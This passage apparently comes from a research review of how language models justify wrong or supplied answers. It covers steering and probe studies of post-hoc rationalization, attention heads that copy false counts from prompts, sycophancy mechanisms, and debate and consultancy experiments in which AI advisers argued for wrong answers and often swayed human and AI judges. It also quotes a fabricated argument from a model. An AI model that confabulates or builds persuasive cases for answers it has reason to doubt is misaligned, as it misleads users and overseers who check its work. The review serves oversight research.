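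The prompts in that experiment did not supply a wrong label. If the direction represents the model's belief, steering made the model treat a wrong option as right, and the model then argued for it. A model told to defend "contradiction" might instead treat the label as wrong internally throughout.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested a similar idea on yes/no questions with five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just after "Let's think step by step:", and computed

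w = (average activations before "yes" answers) − (average activations before "no" answers).

The model is more likely to answer "yes" on a new case when the activations point more in the direction of w. This simple probe predicted the final answer with an AUC of at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and for judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable. It did worst on logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, where written reasoning generally improved the models' accuracy the most. On that task, the models probably worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

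The researchers then took questions that the models had answered correctly and steered the models by adding αw to their activations at every generated token. Here α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes towards "no". Steering with w flipped more answers than steering with random vectors of equal length at right angles to w. The random vectors still flipped up to about half of the answers, as one would expect from a disrupted model guessing between two options.

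In some of the flipped cases, the model made up a fact. Asked about the footballer Lionel Messi, it normally stated a true premise and answered correctly, but after steering it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and gave the opposite answer. Cox and colleagues call this *confabulation*, which resembles inventing a suitcase for the woman at the bus stop. In other cases, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow, like the bus-stop reply that argues for "neutral" and ends on "contradiction". A considerable share of the replies had both faults, especially under strong steering.

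The second pattern may occur because the answer bypasses the written reasoning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the steering may instead have simply pushed the last token towards "yes" or "no", since it continued while the model wrote its final answer. They also had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried, even though a probe could partly predict its answers.

Models can defend an answer they have already settled on, even without any hint or steering. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, and whether the Salar is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres for the first question and correctly answered "no". For the second, it usually answered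 "no" again, incorrectly, and in one reply it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues call this *implicit post-hoc rationalization*. They counted a pair of questions only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. The rate was 13.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. Using probes, they found that this lean was partly encoded before the reasoning began. But they do not claim to have established the cause, because the wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and those facts could then produce the answer.

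### Heads that copy a false description

The best evidence of a mechanism by which models accept a supplied description comes from models that read images. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers showed three models pictures of objects the models had counted correctly, but overstated the number in the prompt. For a picture of three waterlilies, for example, the prompt was "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image." Such a prompt assumes a false count but doesn't tell the model to defend it.

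With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number but accepted the false one in roughly 20 to 40 percent of cases, mostly when it was too high by one. Above four objects, acceptance rose towards 80 or 90 percent, no matter how far the false number exceeded the true one. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models were also less confident of their own counts for larger groups, but for individual pictures, confidence correlated only moderately with acceptance in two models (0.37 and 0.46) and weakly in the third (0.1).

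The researchers ablated attention heads one at a time and ranked them by how often the ablation made the model switch from the false count to the true one. They then removed the top three heads in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in each of the other two models. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of replies to the false requests.

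| Model | False count, intact | False count, random heads removed | False count, chosen heads removed | True count, intact | True count, chosen heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6 | 37.8 | 1.4 | 45.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5 | 54.6 | 3.2 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1 | 58.3 | 10.2 | 30.5 | 70.9 |

Removing the chosen attention heads cut acceptance of the false count by 41 to 54 percentage points, while removing random heads cut it by at most 6. Accuracy on the plain question "How many?" hardly changed in two models and rose by 4 points in LLaVA-OneVision. The models could therefore still recover the true count from the picture in most cases where they would otherwise have accepted the false count in the prompt.

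Removing the same heads also made the models less likely to accept a wrong colour named in the prompt, such as purple for a banana. Acceptance fell from 99 to 5 percent in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80 to 20 percent in Qwen2-VL and from 85 to 45 percent in Janus-Pro. This is a useful check because the researchers had chosen the heads using counts alone.

Many of the heads are in the earliest layers. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have five of their top ten heads in common and are built on the same language model, so the copying probably comes from the language model rather than the parts that process images. A similar mechanism is therefore possible for text labels. After the heads were removed, the models could still repeat a true sentence about a picture in 96 to 100 percent of cases, so the heads are not needed for all copying. Removing them also affected each model differently, with LLaVA-OneVision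 shifting the most attention to the image.

### Fixing the verdict first

Most language models write from left to right, so earlier words can influence later ones. A *masked diffusion* model instead starts with every position of its reply blank and fills the blanks in any order. This lets researchers see whether the verdict or the justification settles first, and hold either one fixed while the model fills in the other.

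*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested LLaDA-8B on 500 real-world claims, each with evidence in the prompt. The model had to call the claim true or false and justify the verdict in about 48 tokens. It settled the verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. Accuracy fell from 86.2 percent with no delay to 71.9 percent when the model had to fill in 90 percent of the reply before the verdict, because errors in the justification overturned correct verdicts.

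In the next test, Devasier fixed a wrong verdict and let the model fill in the justification. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to giving the model a wrong label. The model could not change the verdict, but the prompt still asked it to judge the claim rather than defend a given answer.

A second model, used as a judge, classified 44 percent of the justifications as contradicting the wrong verdict and supporting the right one. The other 56 percent defended the wrong verdict. Of all the justifications, 37 percent did so with faulty logic, 13 percent invented facts and 6 percent failed in other ways. One true claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment but gave no date. The model justifying the verdict wrote that the date was wrong and that she was confirmed on 26 September.

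The high share of contradictions suggests that the evidence often influenced the text more than the fixed verdict. It doesn't prove that the model separately believed the verdict was wrong, because text based only on the evidence would also contradict a wrong verdict.

The justification also influenced the verdict. Devasier gave the model the justifications it had written for wrong verdicts, hid words such as "true" and "supported", and had it fill in only the verdict. Accuracy was 57.3 percent overall and 17.2 percent for true claims. With justifications written by people, it was 97.1 percent. An early verdict is therefore not always final, and a bad justification can lead the model that wrote it to a wrong verdict. Devasier tested only one model of this kind, and left-to-right models may behave differently.

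### Whether the right answer survives

Sometimes a model's output probabilities contain information about the right answer that its replies don't show. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to check whether conclusions followed from their premises. Half did not, but the model answered "yes" every time. Its preference for "yes" over "no" was still stronger for valid conclusions, and ranking the conclusions by this preference gave an AUC of 0.887. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 82 percent. The model had information about validity but set its threshold for answering "no" in the wrong place.

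Pressure can similarly cause a model's final answer to contradict its reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases in which a model's reasoning stayed correct under pressure but its final answer was wrong. In 84 percent of these cases, the correct letter was still the most likely next token immediately after the reasoning. The written reasoning contained the right answer, so a reader could find it without a probe.

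Other evidence suggests that a wrong opinion can stop the right answer from forming. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tracks which answer a Llama model prefers at each layer. When the user stated a wrong opinion, the model's preference shifted towards it from around layers 16 to 19, and the model never strongly preferred the correct answer. By contrast, *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) hypothesizes that the model has to suppress what it knows. It reports that reasoning which gives in to a user is easier to detect in the activations than correct reasoning.

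*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that the model treats an assertion as evidence and gives it too much weight. When a user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models followed the outside source more often, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please the user. A supplied label could have the same effect, particularly if the prompt attributes it to an expert or a dataset. The label would then have changed the model's estimate of the answer, so the model would not be suppressing a different one.

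Agreeing with a false opinion and lying use some of the same attention heads, which seems to support suppression. But *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) points out that the researcher found those heads by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads may respond to whether a statement is true, regardless of what the model does with it.

A more direct test would train a probe for correctness on items without supplied labels, then apply it to new items, once while the model justifies the right label and once while it justifies the wrong one. The probe would be most useful for labels that match popular misconceptions. On questions designed around misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.93 for a method that reads Qwen2-7B's activations and 0.48 for asking the model how likely its answer is to be true. On three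 ordinary question sets, the two methods performed about equally well.

If researchers running such a test told the model that the label was wrong, as Ajwani and colleagues did in their prompts, the probe might detect that statement instead of the model's own assessment.

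## How convincing justifications of wrong answers are

People who read a justification have to judge it from what they already know, sometimes with a chance to ask questions, because they can't inspect the activations of the model that wrote it. Much of the evidence on how often justifications of wrong answers persuade people comes from research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

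In these experiments, an adviser has to argue to a judge for an answer it is given, which amounts to justifying a supplied label. In *consultancy*, one adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half of the time, and the judge questions the adviser before choosing between that answer and an alternative. In *debate*, two advisers argue for different answers, one of which is wrong, and criticise each other before the judge chooses.

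### Dishonest people and early AI advisers

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science fiction stories. The advisers could read the story but the judges could not. Advisers could show judges short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the human advisers were experienced debaters from New York University, and GPT-4 was the adviser in other sessions.

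| Adviser | Judge right after consultancy (%) | Judge right after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 78 |

Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87 percent) than when it argued for the right one (74 percent). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can tell which side GPT-4 is on when it lies clumsily, but still have room for doubt when it makes an honest but unimpressive case. GPT-4 also used its evidence poorly, as 26 percent of the material it quoted in consultancies repeated earlier quotations, compared with 2 percent for people.

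When human consultants succeeded in deceiving the judge, they often did so by leaving out evidence. In 52 percent of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A reader who can see the whole item, such as the two sentences about the woman at the bus stop, is harder to mislead in this way.

AI advisers were more persuasive a year later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used similar questions with GPT-4-Turbo as the adviser. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments, and a selection step kept the one that seemed most persuasive. Human judges were wrong in 22 percent of consultancies and 12 percent of debates, compared with about 40 percent of the time when they had only the question and the two possible answers. Even consultancy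 therefore helped on average, partly because half the consultants were arguing for the correct answer.

Khan and colleagues also varied how hard they selected for persuasiveness, this time with an AI judge. With stronger selection, consultants improved more at arguing for wrong answers than for right ones, and the judge became less accurate. In debates, stronger selection helped the adviser with the right answer more, and the judge became more accurate. The researchers think that chatbots' usual training makes them good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, which leaves selection more room to improve their arguments for incorrect answers. A developer who picks the most convincing of several justifications could therefore make wrong labels harder to detect, unless someone argues the other side.

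These error rates may be higher in ordinary use. The software in both experiments marked genuine quotations, and Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only those. This gave advisers little chance to invent evidence, which models often do when they defend wrong verdicts. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a check, an adviser could make up a different story in which its answer was correct.

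### Arguing against the model's own view

A model that is given a wrong label may have to argue for something it would otherwise reject. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models are less convincing when they do this. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, 300 moral and political questions, five times each, and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides of each question.

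All four models were more persuasive to the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model for opposite sides, it generally preferred the ones against the model's belief. GPT-5 rated these arguments clearer and more relevant for all four models, and the arguments tended to contain more evidence and more attacks on the opponent.

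Carro and colleagues compare this with human lying, which takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI. Another possible explanation for the persuasion result is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. The judge chose the same side in about 85 percent of repeated debates on the same question, no matter which models were arguing. If most models lean the same way on a moral question, arguments for that side will tend to win, and arguing sincerely will appear to be an advantage.

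The questions had no correct answers, so the results apply more directly to contested labels than to wrong ones. They also show that an argument can score well on clarity and evidence and still lose. So a high rubric score for a justification of "contradiction" would not show that it had convinced readers the label was right.

In another part of the experiment, the models read a description of a judge who disagreed with them, then chose which side to defend. They often switched to the judge's side, which they rarely did without the description.

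### People and weaker models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent of these debate experiments, which used a stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5. The model argued for one of two statements, one true and one false, about science and technology topics such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Participants chose a statement and gave their confidence, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again.

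In one example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government had paid for research into such flights and concluded they were not viable. The prompt required the model defending the false statement to maintain that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The model argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This argument is specific and would be good if its premise were true, but Concorde had flown. The opposing debater mentioned Concorde in the same round, but someone talking to a single consultant might never have heard about it.

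The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 | 41 |
| Right after | 53 | 39 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Average confidence before (%) | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after (%) | 68 | 73 |

Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, a significant improvement. Of the 54 participants who started with a wrong answer, 19 gave it up, compared with 4 of the 38 who started with a right one. Guessing again could have raised accuracy somewhat, since participants started below chance, but it probably doesn't explain this difference, because people who guess again should give up right and wrong answers at about the same rate.

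Consultancy changed more minds without making people more accurate. Of the 41 people who started with the right answer, 18 switched to the wrong one, and of the 39 who started with the wrong answer, 16 switched to the right one. Confidence rose more than it did after debates. The consultants may have been very persuasive. If half of the people in each group faced a consultant who disagreed with them, and people switched only towards the consultant's answer, then the consultants won over 34 of about 40 people who disagreed with them, or 85 percent. This estimate is rough, but it is far above the 13 percent of judges that GPT-4 deceived in 2023.

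Even after a debate, 42 percent of participants chose the false statement, compared with a 12 percent error rate in Khan and colleagues' debates. But the two figures come from different tasks. Judges in the earlier experiments could rely on genuine quotations from the stories, while participants here had to weigh unfamiliar claims without checking them.

AI judges were less consistent. Without any instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 84 percent of the time before consultancy and 77 percent afterwards. Debate also lowered its accuracy, from 85 to 79 percent, though this drop could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent after debates, while the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. The researchers think debate gave the models little new information because they already had many of the facts. Debate could still make them abandon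 correct answers, as arguments for wrong exam answers did in Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment.

Discussion among several AI judges could make this worse. Carro and colleagues formed panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to start from true beliefs and others from false ones. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer in 16.5 percent of cases and a wrong one in 8.6 percent. In panels that mixed both models and personas, they gave up a correct answer in 11.1 percent of cases and a wrong one in 27.8 percent. Asking several copies of one model to discuss a justification may therefore be a poor check on it.

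### Explaining another model's answer

The consultants and debaters were all trying to win. An ordinary request to explain an answer is milder, because it assumes the answer is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations produced by this kind of request on people who mostly could not check the answers themselves.

DeepSeek-R1 answered mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-V3 then received each problem with R1's answer and a prompt to explain in up to 250 words "why this predicted answer is correct". V3 had not chosen the answer and was not told that it might be wrong. Of the user studies here, this one comes closest to testing justifications of supplied labels.

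The participants had finished high school but generally lacked the training to solve such problems. Each saw eight problems, four with right answers and four with wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. The researchers split them into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Three others saw the answer with either V3's one-sided justification, R1's full reasoning or a summary of that reasoning. The last group saw V3's arguments for and against the answer, up to 250 words per side.

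One-sided justifications raised the share of answers that people accepted from 57.3 to 66.0 percent. Palod and colleagues' main measure, *false trust*, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It doesn't directly show how many wrong answers got through, but that follows from

wrong answers accepted = acceptance × false trust ÷ 0.5.

Multiplying acceptance by false trust gives the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted. Dividing by 0.5, the share of answers that were wrong, turns this into a share of the wrong answers:

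- one-sided justification: 0.660 × 0.439 ÷ 0.5 = 0.58
- answer only: 0.573 × 0.473 ÷ 0.5 = 0.54
- arguments for and against: 0.573 × 0.409 ÷ 0.5 = 0.47

The table gives percentages for all five conditions. The last column is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of right and wrong answers accepted.

| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
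|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3 | 47.3 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| One-sided justification | 66.0 | 43.9 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3 | 40.9 | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |
| Full reasoning | 64.5 | 41.9 | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Summary of reasoning | 58.5 | 43.6 | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |

False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. However, this ratio is a poor measure of how many wrong answers people accept, because it falls when they accept more right ones. With one-sided justifications, it fell even though people accepted slightly more wrong answers.

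In the study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided justifications raised acceptance by 13.6 points for right answers and 3.8 for wrong ones, so people distinguished the two better than they did without any text. The researchers nevertheless describe reasoning traces and one-sided justifications as "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. If so, acceptance should have risen about equally for both. They also write that only the two-sided text truly improved people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but R1's full reasoning produced the same overall accuracy as that text, 60.4 percent, and a slightly larger difference in acceptance between right and wrong answers.

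The samples are too small for firm conclusions. Each acceptance rate for right or wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments, so it could easily be off by 10 points. The 3.8-point rise for wrong answers and the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided texts may both be due to chance. The rise for right answers is about twice its standard error, but that standard error doesn't account for each person having judged several answers.

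The researchers' description fits better for problems that participants said they could not solve. With one-sided justifications, participants judged 51.2 percent of these answers correctly, about the same as guessing, and more than half of the answers they accepted were wrong. Their accuracy was 56.7 percent with arguments for and against, and 58.9 percent with R1's full reasoning. One-sided justifications may therefore do little to help people spot wrong answers to problems they can't solve, which is when they most need an explanation.

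The two-sided text may have helped partly because readers could take weak objections as a sign that the answer was right. In a published example, R1 had correctly evaluated an integral, and V3 argued against the answer by saying that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or make an error when integrating by parts. These objections would apply to almost any calculus problem, and neither identified an actual error. But the two-sided text could also be twice as long, which may have given people more to work with.

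Participants also thought the one-sided justifications explained more than they could. In 83 percent of responses to these justifications, they agreed that the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They agreed in only 56.5 percent of responses to R1's full reasoning, even though R1 had produced that reasoning before its answer. V3 was given only the problem and the final answer, so its justifications were not faithful accounts of how R1 had worked, although these readers found them plausible.

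### Whether a justification exposes an error

A justification of a wrong answer can help a reader if it makes the mistake visible. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) call this property *error verifiability*. It measures whether a text helps someone judge if an answer is right, unlike simulatability, which measures whether the text helps them guess the answer.

To measure how convincing a justification is, a rater judges the answer first without it and then with it. Zhu and colleagues sort the cases into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the rater's first judgment was correct.

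| | First judgment incorrect | First judgment correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Missed error: does the rater now reject the answer? | Caught error: does the rater still reject it? |
| Right answer | Doubted answer: does the rater now accept it? | Trusted answer: does the rater still accept it? |

The score for each cell is the share of cases in which the rater judges correctly after reading the justification. *Balanced error verifiability* is the average of the four:

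v_bal = ¼ × (missed errors now caught + caught errors still caught + doubted answers now accepted + trusted answers still accepted).

Balancing the cells prevents a rater from scoring well by trusting a model that is usually right. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, a rater who accepts every answer judges 90 percent of them correctly. But that rater scores 0 in both cells for wrong answers and 1 in both cells for right ones, so v_bal is 0.5, the same as for random guessing.

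In the bus-stop example, most raters would reject the label "contradiction" before reading any justification, so it counts as a caught error. The argument about standing still would lower the score if it persuaded them to accept the label. The vacuous reply probably wouldn't change their judgment. A reply that ended up arguing for "neutral" could raise the score if the rater had at first accepted "contradiction".

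Three small commercial models served as raters. They could write brief working when they saw only the answer, but not when they also saw the justification, so a change in judgment is not always due to the justification. Zhu and colleagues chose this setup because it best matched human judgments in a study with 19 undergraduates. The students judged 83.6 percent of mathematics answers correctly without justifications and 80.9 percent with them. People who can work out the answer themselves may gain little from a model's justification.

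#### What training changed

Zhu and colleagues scored two open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, at four stages of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. It is then trained to imitate example replies, and later *preference training* teaches it to favour replies that evaluators liked over ones they rejected. The table gives Tulu's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

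| Stage | Accuracy | Missed errors now caught | Caught errors still caught | Doubted answers now accepted | Trusted answers still accepted | v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.324 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 | 0.737 |
| After imitation | 0.659 | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 0.854 |
| After preference training | 0.822 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 | 0.823 |
| Final | 0.882 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 | 0.839 |

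Preference training made Tulu more accurate but made its wrong answers harder to catch. Of the wrong answers that raters missed at first, the share they caught after reading the justification fell from 0.717 to 0.602. This share fell in six of the eight comparisons across both models and four sets of questions. Of the wrong answers that raters caught at first, the share they still rejected after reading the justification fell in all eight.

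Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training removes clues to mistakes by making every reply more fluent. But Tulu's share of wrong answers also fell from 34 to 18 percent after preference training. If Tulu stopped making the obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones would be harder to spot even if its writing style had stayed the same.

From the base model to the final one, v_bal rose in all eight comparisons, mainly because raters became better at accepting right answers. The average of the two cells for wrong answers rose in five comparisons and fell in three. The researchers conclude that verifiability does not rise with accuracy. That is true of Tulu after the imitation stage on GSM8K, where accuracy rose by 22 points and v_bal fell slightly, but not of training as a whole.

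Comparisons between finished models support the conclusion better. On GSM8K, three small open models had v_bal scores between 0.76 and 0.80, while four larger and more accurate models scored between 0.57 and 0.65. DeepSeek-V3 was right 96 percent of the time, but raters caught only 7 percent of the errors they had missed at first. Figures for accurate models are uncertain because these models make few errors to judge. Llama 4 Maverick was a clear exception on harder mathematics problems, with 90 percent accuracy and the highest v_bal of the seven models, 0.833.

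#### Which remedies helped

Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style did not reliably help. On GSM8K, numbered steps, formal wording and simpler text all lowered v_bal for every model Zhu and colleagues tested. Adding hedges when a model reported low confidence, or otherwise seemed uncertain, barely helped either. Hedging every justification or none usually worked about as well, because the models' confidence did not show which answers were wrong.

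Two remedies helped, each on one kind of question, by adding information that the original justification lacked:

- *Reflect-and-rephrase* compares the justification with other answers to the same question, then rewrites it to point out where they disagree. It raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 on mathematics, mostly by exposing wrong answers, but did not help consistently on factual questions.
- *Oracle-rephrase* has a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim. The rewritten text keeps the answer but adds notes beside claims that are false or that the checker could not verify. It raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086 on factual questions.

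Both methods turn the justification partly into an objection, because the text may list reasons to doubt an answer and then give that answer anyway. The second method also needs a checker that knows more than the original model, and someone with such a checker could ask it the question directly.

The models in these tests justified their own answers. They tend to make mistakes on hard questions, which the raters may also find hard. A supplied label can be wrong even on an easy question. The rater could reject that label without help, so a justification could only make the rater's judgment worse. The same four cells would work equally well for supplied labels if "right" and "wrong" referred to the label in the prompt.

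### Models that read justifications

A model used to check answers may also respond to faults in the justification. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, tested this on 400 questions that required combining several facts. A DeepSeek model read the evidence, an answer and a justification, and judged whether the answer was supported. Zhang and Wu changed only the justification, by paraphrasing it, replacing a key name or date with a wrong one, or making it point to a different answer.

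Paraphrasing the justification changed the model's judgment in at most 2.5 percent of cases, while planting errors in it changed the judgment in 10 to 22 percent. When the prompt also told the model to check the justification, planted errors changed the judgment in 34 to 55 percent. The original justifications changed accuracy by at most one point compared with giving the model no justification.

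The model may be right to keep accepting an answer after someone corrupts its justification, because the evidence can still support the answer. But the model also accepted bad justifications. Zhang and Wu had a person review ten cases in which the model accepted an answer with a corrupted justification. The reviewer, who didn't know the model's judgment, rejected nine of them or marked them unclear. Zhang and Wu deliberately looked for problem cases, so this result doesn't give an overall error rate.

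Part of the problem was that the question asked for a single judgment of "supported", which can refer to the answer, the reasons or both. When the researchers asked about the answer and the justification separately on one set of questions, the model called the justification unfaithful in 109 of the 131 cases where it had previously accepted the answer despite a planted error. Mancoridis and Hitzig similarly found that models can often recognise flaws in reasons they wrote on request.
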